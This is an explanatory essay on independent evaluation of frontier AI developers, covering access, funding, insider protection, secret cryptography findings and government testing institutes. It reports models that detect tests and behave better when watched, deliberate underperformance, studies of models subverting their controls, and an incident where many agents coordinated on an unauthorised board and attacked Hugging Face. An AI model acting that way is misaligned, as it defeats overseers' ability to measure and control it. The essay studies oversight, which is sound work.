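People can easily read too much into a conclusion at the first level. Suppose evaluators try 300 times to get useful help with an attack and never succeed. The true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would succeed about ten times. An attacker with better methods might succeed more often, because the result covers only the methods the evaluators used.

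The agreements of November 2026 fit neither scheme neatly. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Its access, including to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, will be about as deep as the second assurance level requires. But Apollo will study only whether models try to subvert the controls on them and whether anyone would notice, so even a very good study could leave it with nothing to report about whether OpenAI protects its weights from theft.

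### Why evaluation awareness strengthens the case for access

Evaluators have another reason to ask for more than query access. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, can make its test results a poor guide to how it behaves in real use. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose low rate of deception in tests might have reflected good behaviour or awareness of the test.

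With invented numbers, suppose that a model breaks its instructions in 5% of real tasks but in only 0.5% of tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

The measured rate is less than a third of the real rate, and running more tests would not correct the error. If the evaluators could identify which tests the model had recognised, they could analyse the others separately and find the real rate of 5%.

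The model's raw reasoning may help evaluators tell when it suspects a test, but only if it writes that suspicion down. Its internal activity may reveal more. Charnock and colleagues cite research on models with public weights in which tools that read this activity helped to detect deliberate underperformance. These tools can be wrong, and tests that a model fails to recognise may differ from real work in other ways, so a score corrected for the model's suspicion would still be an estimate.

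Evaluators can get around the problem if the company lets them search the logs of a model's everyday internal work, where they can see what it did when nobody had set a test. Apollo plans to check whether OpenAI's models have attempted subversion during internal use. A model might suspect a test during internal use too, but it would be doing real work.

### Why access is not yet evidence

Leading AI companies have committed to giving evaluators access, but access does not guarantee useful results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure them. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators.

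METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows that the distinction in the Brookings title is real. OpenAI gave METR more than most evaluators get, including the final model, a version without guardrails, the raw reasoning and written answers to questions about risk. But METR (2026) warned that its measurement of the model's performance on software tasks depended heavily on how METR chose to handle the results. Another competent team with the same access might have published a noticeably different number.

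Cotra sees a similar difficulty with loss of control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only better at those tests. Even an evaluator with full access to the company would lack a settled method for telling which.

If a dangerous model would pass an evaluation about as often as a safe one, officials learn almost nothing from a pass, even if the evaluators had the model's weights. Evaluators should therefore work out beforehand what access they need to tell the two apart, and report afterwards what the company refused. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish such a report, covering what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

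### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Good evidence about a risk has little value if nobody responds to it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper, Singh and colleagues looked for responses to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could point to a safety hazard under the developers' own published policies.

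A subset of 179 findings met stricter criteria for significant risk. For each, the researchers searched for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and linked to the finding. Responses could include a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

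The 86% of serious warnings that the study counted as getting no response is closer to an upper limit on inaction than an estimate of it. Companies often fix problems quietly, or fix them before release without saying who found them, and they may prefer to do so. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants evaluators to allow time for repairs before they publish. If OpenAI then made the repair without crediting the evaluator, the study would count it as no response.

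Still, outsiders can't tell whether a company has quietly fixed a problem or left it alone. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up. Casper also contributed to the access framework and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so it is no surprise that the recommendations agree. As a first step, companies could reply publicly to each serious finding within a fixed time, stating whether they have fixed the problem, dispute it or accept the risk. This would take little effort, and a later study could then measure what companies did instead of what they announced.

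### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In the best-documented outside investigation so far, access came with dependence on the company being investigated. Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then brought in two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own.

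The investigators had too much material to read themselves. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. At a minute per message, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, reports that the investigators used AI for much of the analysis, which took an estimated $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. That sum would pay for an entire audit at the first assurance level.

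The investigators warned that this could weaken the investigation. The financial side is probably the smaller worry, because the website noze describes the work as unpaid, credits can't cover anyone's salary, and they very likely cost OpenAI less than their list price. But a small non-profit could not easily have paid the bill itself, so OpenAI in effect decided how thorough the analysis could be. The investigators also relied on AI to judge the behaviour of AI, and a model might miss the same things in the transcripts that it would miss in its own work. Checking a random sample by hand and repeating part of the analysis with another company's model would show how serious this second problem was.

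OpenAI also set the scope, asking the team to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period includes many of the key events, but it leaves out most of what OpenAI did beforehand that made the attack possible and most of what it did afterwards to contain it. Although the two reports came out on the same day, the investigators' report does not confirm OpenAI's. Redwood Research explains that the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming it was outside their remit. The two accounts aren't independent either, because OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its own analysis.

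OpenAI could redact the investigators' report and comment on the draft. The investigators stated that, except where the report noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The report was still partly independent, even though a company that disliked such a report could refuse access next time. Three outsiders examined internal records that the public could not see and published 91 pages about them. They also disclosed the conditions, so readers can discount the findings as they see fit. Nobody had asked them to establish whether OpenAI's management was at fault, and they could hardly have done so.

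### Money, contracts and staff

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. Their other funding came from a small set of donors, companies and governments. The study covers only what organisations had disclosed.

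*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that payment never depend on the result, but points out that an auditor who hopes for more work may still hold back criticism. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10 or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor with equal clients would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and there are not many more frontier developers than that. The paper suggests that the limit may have to be higher, or that auditors could take on other kinds of clients.

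An outside evaluator's contract affects what the public learns. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post about it. OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo and Transluce are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Transluce has similar rights, takes no payment and will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

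Transluce and Apollo still face limits on what they can publish. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though one of those models led the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found the same fault again, the board's committee would learn of it but the public would not. Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

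Critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but considers the September pledge unfulfilled. That seems fair for the terms so far, though the pilots are only the first phase, and OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027.

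People also move between evaluators and developers, and many experts own shares in AI companies. Excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, require everyone else to disclose theirs, and impose a waiting period on anyone who moves between an evaluator and a developer. Former employees could still work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. OpenAI's November protocols also include conflict disclosures and waiting periods, but OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. Screening for security risks is reasonable, but OpenAI could also use this power to keep out a known critic.

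An evaluator may become a takeover target. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's refusal is a good sign, but other firms may notice how much a developer's goodwill could be worth.

### Other ways to pay and choose evaluators

Pooled funds would break the direct financial link between an evaluator and the company it examines. Developers, insurers and charities could all contribute, and an independent board would commission the work. But the largest contributors to a voluntary fund can threaten to leave. The testing body that Demis Hassabis has proposed, paid for by the leading companies, would face this problem. A fund that relied on charities would avoid it, but evaluators already depend on a small number of donors, who have their own opinions about AI.

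With a compulsory levy, companies could not withdraw their money in protest. The PCAOB, which oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States, gets most of its budget this way. But a levy needs a law, which takes time, and it moves some of the influence from companies to politicians. A levy also needs a threshold, because a fee that OpenAI would hardly notice could burden a university or a small developer.

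Evaluators could also insist on the right to publish their results. The company would get a fixed period to repair faults and could remove only certain kinds of information, such as trade secrets and details that would help attackers. A neutral person would settle disputes. This arrangement needs no new money and could start immediately, but it does not require companies to give evaluators access. Companies that fear embarrassment may choose the most accommodating evaluator or share less, so the published results could be complete even though the testing was shallow.

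Random assignment prevents a company from choosing its own evaluator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested the idea in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had been hiring and paying their own pollution auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment.

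Testing a frontier model is also much harder than measuring smoke. Only a handful of organisations can do it, and fewer still can test for biological weapons capabilities, so a random draw would often have only one or two candidates. Each new evaluator would have to learn the company's systems, and more people would know its secrets. Random assignment also conflicts with the higher assurance levels, which depend on the same lead auditor staying for years. A workable compromise might be to keep one long-term auditor, paid from a fund, and assign a second at random to recheck part of the work.

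### Protecting insiders and critics

Evaluators also depend on people who know where to look, many of them employees. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

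The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak, who had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, told the Associated Press that the company's complaint was about how to communicate with METR, and that the job was to talk to METR. According to NPR, the three also worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators.

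Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to inform an evaluator can share more than the rules allow, especially if the rules are unclear. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the findings of OpenAI's investigation to judge, but those may contain the information OpenAI wants to protect.

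In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Their fear is plausible, although they had a grievance and could not observe the company from inside after they left. An employee who saw how the company treated the evaluators' main contact might well hesitate to raise a concern. The effect would also be hard to detect, because an evaluator can't count conversations that never took place. An anonymous annual staff survey run by an outsider would give better evidence than either side has offered.

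NPR reports that under the November agreements, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, but under this rule an employee with a complaint about the company can't raise it with Apollo in confidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes protected channels through which employees can report concerns and, at the highest assurance level, rewards for those who reveal hidden computing or theft. Rewards may attract false or exaggerated reports, so someone independent would have to check each one. Companies could take two simpler steps right away by agreeing with evaluators in writing on what staff may discuss and having a neutral person review any dismissal that follows from contact with an evaluator.

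A developer can close the account of an outside researcher who probes its model without permission, or threaten to sue. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect people who do such research in good faith and follow established practice. Deciding who qualifies is difficult because an attacker can also claim to be doing research. But researchers who work independently owe the developer nothing and can publish what they find without its approval.

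## Checking claims whose details cannot be published

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that should withstand future quantum computers.

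The US National Security Agency (NSA) had given the first official warning three days earlier, when it advised operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms now in use (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

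### What the public knows and what it has to trust

Outsiders can be fairly sure that the companies found something. Two competitors made the claim together, two governments backed it, and both companies promised to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned. They would be unlikely to commit to that much work just for publicity. Outsiders can also partly check whether the companies keep the promise, because anyone who connects to a web server can see which kinds of encryption it supports.

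The public has to take almost everything else on trust. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government have said whether the affected standards are broken or only somewhat weaker than people thought. The AI's contribution is also unclear. The companies wrote that their researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which could mean that a model did nearly all the work or that people guided every step. The British confirmation doesn't clarify this, because Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. So the announcement is fairly strong evidence that the cryptography has a flaw, but weak evidence of what an AI system can do by itself.

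Official statements also seemed to conflict. On the day the NSA issued its urgent advice, it and two other agencies said that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". *Confused by warnings?* (Kobie, 2026) reported this as a disagreement within the government. Both statements can be true. Organisations have to start replacing encryption long before an attack is practical, because the work takes years and spies already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. But readers who didn't know the details could not tell whether the urgent advice was a precaution or a response to an emergency.

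Experts began to guess. Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of encryption that protect most connections (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's wording, in a hastily written post, that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap (Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, soon asked how strong those curves would be if the rumours were true.

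Investors reacted to the same guesses. Bitcoin depends on elliptic curves, and on 4 December its price fell below $50,000 for the first time since August 2024 (Revell, *Bitcoin falls below $50,000 as NSA quantum computing warning rattles crypto markets*, 2026). By early the next day it was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November (Inquisitr, *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022*, 2026). The warnings cannot explain the whole fall, because four weeks of that period came before the NSA's advice. The bank Standard Chartered also halved its bitcoin forecast for 2027, because a network that nobody controls may be slow to change its encryption.

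Another result from the same week caused less confusion because people could read it. On 30 November Anthropic published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that by 2 December Britain's cyber agency had publicly advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables. Anthropic could publish this result because it was harmless, so the comparison slightly understates the case for secrecy.

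### Four ways to share a secret result

A claimant can do more than publish everything or ask for trust. The table lists four options, starting with the most open.

| Option | What it can prove | To whom | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish everything after a delay | The whole claim | Everyone, but only at the end | The claimant can keep extending the delay |
| Publish a summary and restrict the details to an annex | That the summary matches the evidence | Readers of the annex | Experts may work out the rest from the summary |
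| Have a panel of cleared experts review it | The answers to a few agreed questions | People who trust the panel | Members cannot show their reasoning |
| Have two or more governments confirm it | That each government's experts accept the claim | Other officials, and citizens who trust them | The governments may share a source or an interest |

A delay needs an end date, or at least a condition that outsiders can check. In the cryptography case, publication could wait until the companies have moved their own systems in 2027, or until the end of 2030, Britain's deadline for moving the highest-priority systems.

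A good public summary includes everything that would not help an attacker, and lists what it leaves out and why. The December statement could have explained how much of the work the models did, how many attempts failed and whether the two companies had found the same weakness. None of this would obviously help anyone break encryption. Naming the algorithms is a harder choice, because it would help defenders decide what to replace first but also show attackers where to look.

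A panel could answer such questions without publishing the method. Its members would study the work in a secure room and report whether the attack is correct, roughly what resources it would require, and whether secrecy is still justified. The panel should include someone skeptical of the claim and should publish any dissent. But a government that grants the security clearances also decides who can serve, and few people have both a clearance and the right expertise. The joint statement does not mention such a panel.

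Confirmation by a second government is much stronger evidence if its experts repeat the work. Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels, and Martin does not report whether British cryptographers checked it themselves. If they did not, Britain's confirmation adds little to the American one. A rival government's confirmation would be more convincing than an ally's, but nobody will give a rival a working attack to get it.

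### Fixing a result without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment lets a claimant prove later what it knew today. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters that serves as a fingerprint. With the widely used function SHA-256, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The claimant takes four steps:

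1. Write the result down in full and add a long random number.
2. Compute the fingerprint of the whole document.
3. Publish the fingerprint somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper or several public archives.
4. When it is safe, publish the document and the random number, so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing the document's contents. If the document contained only the name of a weak algorithm, they could compute the fingerprint of every likely name and see which one matched.

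A match proves that the document existed by that date and has not changed since. It doesn't prove that the document is true, and nothing forces the claimant to reveal it. A dishonest company could also commit to ten conflicting predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. To rule this out, claimants should number their commitments and promise to reveal all of them by a stated date.

Commitments are practical now and take almost no effort. Anthropic published some in April for software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found, but the December statement includes none. If each company had published a fingerprint with that statement, the fingerprints would later have shown what each company knew by that day and whether they had found the same thing.

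### Proving a claim without showing the method

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains the idea with a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. The proving software turns each step of the program into a mathematical relationship between the computer's state before and after the step, and the proof shows that all these relationships hold. Anyone can then confirm that the program ran correctly on two numbers that add up to 5, but can't tell whether they were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

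Google used such a proof in March 2026 for a real attack. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced that a future quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic components, could break 256-bit elliptic curves in minutes. Earlier estimates had put the number of qubits about 20 times higher. Google kept secret its circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations. Symbolic Software (2026) considered this a reasonable way to avoid giving future attackers a blueprint.

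In Google's proof, the secret input was a circuit for the central step of the attack. A public program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs, checked every answer and counted the circuit's operations and qubits. A circuit that failed on one input in a thousand would pass all the checks only about once in 8,000 tries. One that failed on one in ten thousand would pass about 41% of the time, but such rare errors hardly matter to an attacker. The proof did not cover the estimates of 500,000 physical qubits and a runtime of a few minutes, which also depend on assumptions about hardware that nobody has built.

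Less than three weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits forged a better proof without improving the attack. Google's program counted the most resource-intensive kind of operation, but a bug let an altered circuit skip the counter. The program reported zero of these operations when the forged circuit used nearly six million. Another bug allowed steps that no quantum computer could perform. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims. Trail of Bits concluded that a zero-knowledge proof still requires trust, but in the software instead of the scientists.

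Anthropic and OpenAI could have published a similar proof, but a zero-knowledge proof hides only the method, not the claim being proved. They would have had to name the algorithm or prove something vaguer, such as that at least one algorithm on a list is weak. The proof format would also have mattered. Google's proof used a compact format that relies on elliptic curves, so a bad enough weakness in those curves might let people who knew about it forge proofs. Formats built only on hash functions avoid this problem.

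In a simpler demonstration, outsiders could publish an encryption puzzle whose answer nobody knows, and the company could solve it. Checking the answer would take a moment and reveal nothing about the method. If the attack were too slow for a full-sized puzzle, the company could solve a smaller one that is still beyond any public method. Like a proof, the demonstration would show everyone which algorithm is affected.

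Claims about AI models are much harder to prove this way. A developer could in principle prove that a secret model got a certain score on a test, but proving an operation takes far more computing than performing it, and a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 performs about 74 trillion operations to write 1,000 word fragments. Proving the results of whole tests of frontier models is still only a proposal. The developer would also have to commit to the model's weights, or nobody could tell whether the model in the proof was the one on sale.

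### Testing a model without seeing it

Private evaluation is for cases where the developer wants to keep its model secret and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret. The most practical method uses a chip that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it.

1. The two sides agree on a test program that puts the questions to the model and releases only the overall score. Both inspect its code.
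2. They load the program onto the chip.
3. The chip issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running, and both sides check it.
4. The developer sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends the questions, each encrypted so that only this program can read them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the score and deletes the rest.

The evaluator then doesn't have to rely on the developer's promise not to store the questions. Nvidia already sells AI chips with this kind of protection, so a fixed test with mechanical grading is feasible. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken the protections on earlier secure chips, often by tampering with the hardware. Developers usually control the computers their models run on, so running the test in a neutral data centre would be safer.

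An evaluator who sees only a score also cannot tell whether the model refused or lacked the ability, or notice that a badly worded question confused it. The method is therefore better for making a final measurement than for searching for unknown dangers. The program could release a few randomly chosen answers to the evaluator, but this would reveal more about the model.

Mathematical techniques that compute directly on encrypted data do not need the special chip, but they are too slow for frontier models. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which sets out priorities for AI safety research, lists secure access for independent third parties among the problems that still need work.

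### What computer security has learned about secrecy

Security researchers have argued for decades about what to do with a newly discovered flaw. Babbush and Neven describe the two extremes. Supporters of no disclosure say that publishing a flaw shows criminals how to exploit it. Supporters of full disclosure reply that people can protect themselves only if they know about the flaw, and that publicity makes companies repair it. Most of the field has settled on a compromise, in which the finder tells the software's maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. Some organisations set strict deadlines so that a slow company can't keep a flaw secret indefinitely. According to Trail of Bits, the best practice is to wait 30 days after a repair becomes available before publishing, so that users can install it.

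This compromise depends on the secret lasting until the repair is in place. Google's circuits stayed secret for two months. Then the French researcher André Schrottenloher published circuits that needed similar resources, having worked out the key ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Craig Gidney, a member of that team, writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that he had not expected the secret to last the year and now thinks the team should just have published. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem and shows them that it can be solved, which is sometimes the hardest part. It also identifies the people who know the solution to anyone willing to threaten them for it.

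AI may shorten the life of such secrets, because several groups can use similar models on the same problem. In summer 2026, two teams solved the same open problem in quantum encryption on the same day, according to UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Anthropic and OpenAI also found their weaknesses separately. Suppose, using an invented figure, that the chance of an adversary finding the same weakness is 5% each month. The chance that no adversary has found it would be 70% at the end of June 2027 and 8% at the end of 2030. The companies might never know, because a spy agency that found the weakness would be unlikely to announce it.

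But Gidney's preference for open publication probably doesn't extend to the December discovery. Google's attack needs a quantum computer that does not exist yet, so publishing it would not endanger anyone for some time. Valsorda suspects that the new attack runs on ordinary computers. If so, attackers could use it on the day of publication, or as soon as they had enough computing power.

The usual compromise also assumes that someone can repair the flaw. With cryptography, the repair is to replace the algorithm in countless systems, and it cannot protect messages that spies have already copied. With AI models, it depends on what the flaw is:

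- *A trick that gets round a closed model's safeguards.* The developer can block the trick or withdraw the model, and every user gets the change immediately. This is close to ordinary security, except that variations of the trick may still work, including on other companies' models.
- *The same trick on a model with public weights.* The developer can't recall the copies or make their owners install anything. Waiting for a repair achieves little, so the finder has to weigh a warning to users against the help it gives attackers.
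- *A dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen.* Even deleting the model doesn't remove the danger if others will soon build similar ones. The protection has to come from outside, for example from companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

For a dangerous ability, the delay in publishing details should therefore last until outside defences are ready, and someone has to be responsible for building them. The finding that a model has the ability can usually be published much earlier. But as Gidney's experience suggests, just knowing that something is possible may already help a capable attacker.

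### When secrecy is justified and when it is abused

The best argument for secrecy is that a company can publish later but cannot undo publication. Whitehouse expected the December discovery to remain a matter for national security agencies and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Publishing a working method could quickly change that. Gidney similarly argues that a quantum computer that can break encryption probably won't exist within a few years, but that a chance of more than 10% is enough to worry anyone responsible for security.

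Secrecy has drawbacks even when it is justified. Companies that were briefed on which algorithms are weak can decide what to replace first, but other defenders cannot. Other researchers also lose the chance to find mistakes or look for related weaknesses. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (July 2026), argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is just choosing its new standards. People will have more reason to trust those standards if they survive attacks, but only if the attacks are public.

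Ordinary results can also be labelled dangerous. On 30 November The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematics that might break cryptography. The passage quoted in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) includes factoring whole numbers, a classic problem in mathematics, among the sensitive topics. Caution was reasonable at the time, but a rule this broad would also hold back harmless results and ones that defenders need.

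A company can label details hazardous to hide a weak test. Attackers gain little or nothing from learning how many questions a model answered, how many runs the company made, how the people in the comparison group did or how large the margin of error was. A company that withholds such facts as hazardous should have to explain how anyone could misuse them. It could also give a neutral reviewer a list of everything it withheld, with a reason and a review date for each item.

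Other companies may exaggerate a danger to get attention. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and critics accused it of seeking publicity. It released the model that November, reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The original worry may still have been sincere, since a precaution can be sensible even if nothing goes wrong. But the critics could not disprove the danger in February, and OpenAI got publicity whether or not the danger was real.

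It is a good sign if a company warns the people who can fix a problem before telling the press and accepts some disadvantage to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI did both in December. But they also had an interest in the outcome, because they used the statement to defend their research on breaking cryptography, which some people wanted to restrict. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Goldwasser may well be right, but the public cannot yet judge whether this research was worth the risk. The companies could let the public judge by publishing a cryptographic commitment to their full results now and naming the date or condition on which they will open it.

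## What governments can build, fund and require

The public depends largely on two companies to release the evidence behind December's cryptography announcement. Governments can reduce this kind of dependence by testing models themselves, paying others to check claims, and requiring companies by law to hand over evidence. They can also make it worse by testing in secret.

### Testing models in public institutes

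The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in November 2023, is a research organisation inside a government department. It lists a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority use of public computing worth over £1.5 billion, and access to leading models before release, which companies grant voluntarily. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models and with attracting top technical people for less than companies pay. But they point out that it can't compel a company to share a model, and warn that its access has been under threat. A month earlier, the government had announced plans to adjust legislation on AI security (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

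The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also relies on agreements with companies. Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal effort at NIST in 2023, argued in Tech Policy Press that its consortium of more than 200 organisations worked well and spread common practices on child safety, biodefence and tracing the origin of AI-generated material. But he thinks the institute also needed teams of testers working inside and alongside the leading AI companies, and its small staff had neither the money nor the access for this. Congress had allowed the institute up to $10 million in the 2024 budget.

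Taylor compares today's tests to checking a computer chip only at the end of the production line, when the manufacturer learns that it failed but not which step went wrong. The attack on Hugging Face supports the comparison, because it happened during OpenAI's internal testing. But OpenAI had plenty of its own staff there and still didn't link the attack to its tests until five days after Hugging Face had stopped it. Government testers working at OpenAI would have needed the right logs and the time to read them. Taylor now runs Axiomatic AI, a company that may benefit if governments start to demand verified systems.

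CAISI publishes some of its work, including its evaluations of DeepSeek. In July 2026 it and the UK institute issued a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives success rates with 95% confidence intervals on a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Taylor wants CAISI to run public tests alongside its classified ones. The public tests would show what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured.

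### How the UK institute reported a strong result

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. Unlike the institute's earlier networks of this kind, it had no weakness planted for models to find. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

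GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all twelve runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429, and an unrelated fault ended its twelfth run early. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed in every run. The institute also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its networks before.

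The institute stated the limits just as prominently. In the second of the two sentences in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI warns that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) repeats most of the other limits in the table. The right-hand column gives each limit's probable effect on the claim that the model could break into a real company.

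| Test condition | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Overstates what ordinary users could do with the public version |
| No security team watching | Overstates success against an active defence |
| A setup error gave the models extra access to internal systems | Overstates their ability to get in from outside |
| Small network, no cloud systems or real users | Unclear, since there are fewer ways in but also less to search |
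| No internet access | Probably understates ability, since real attackers can look things up |

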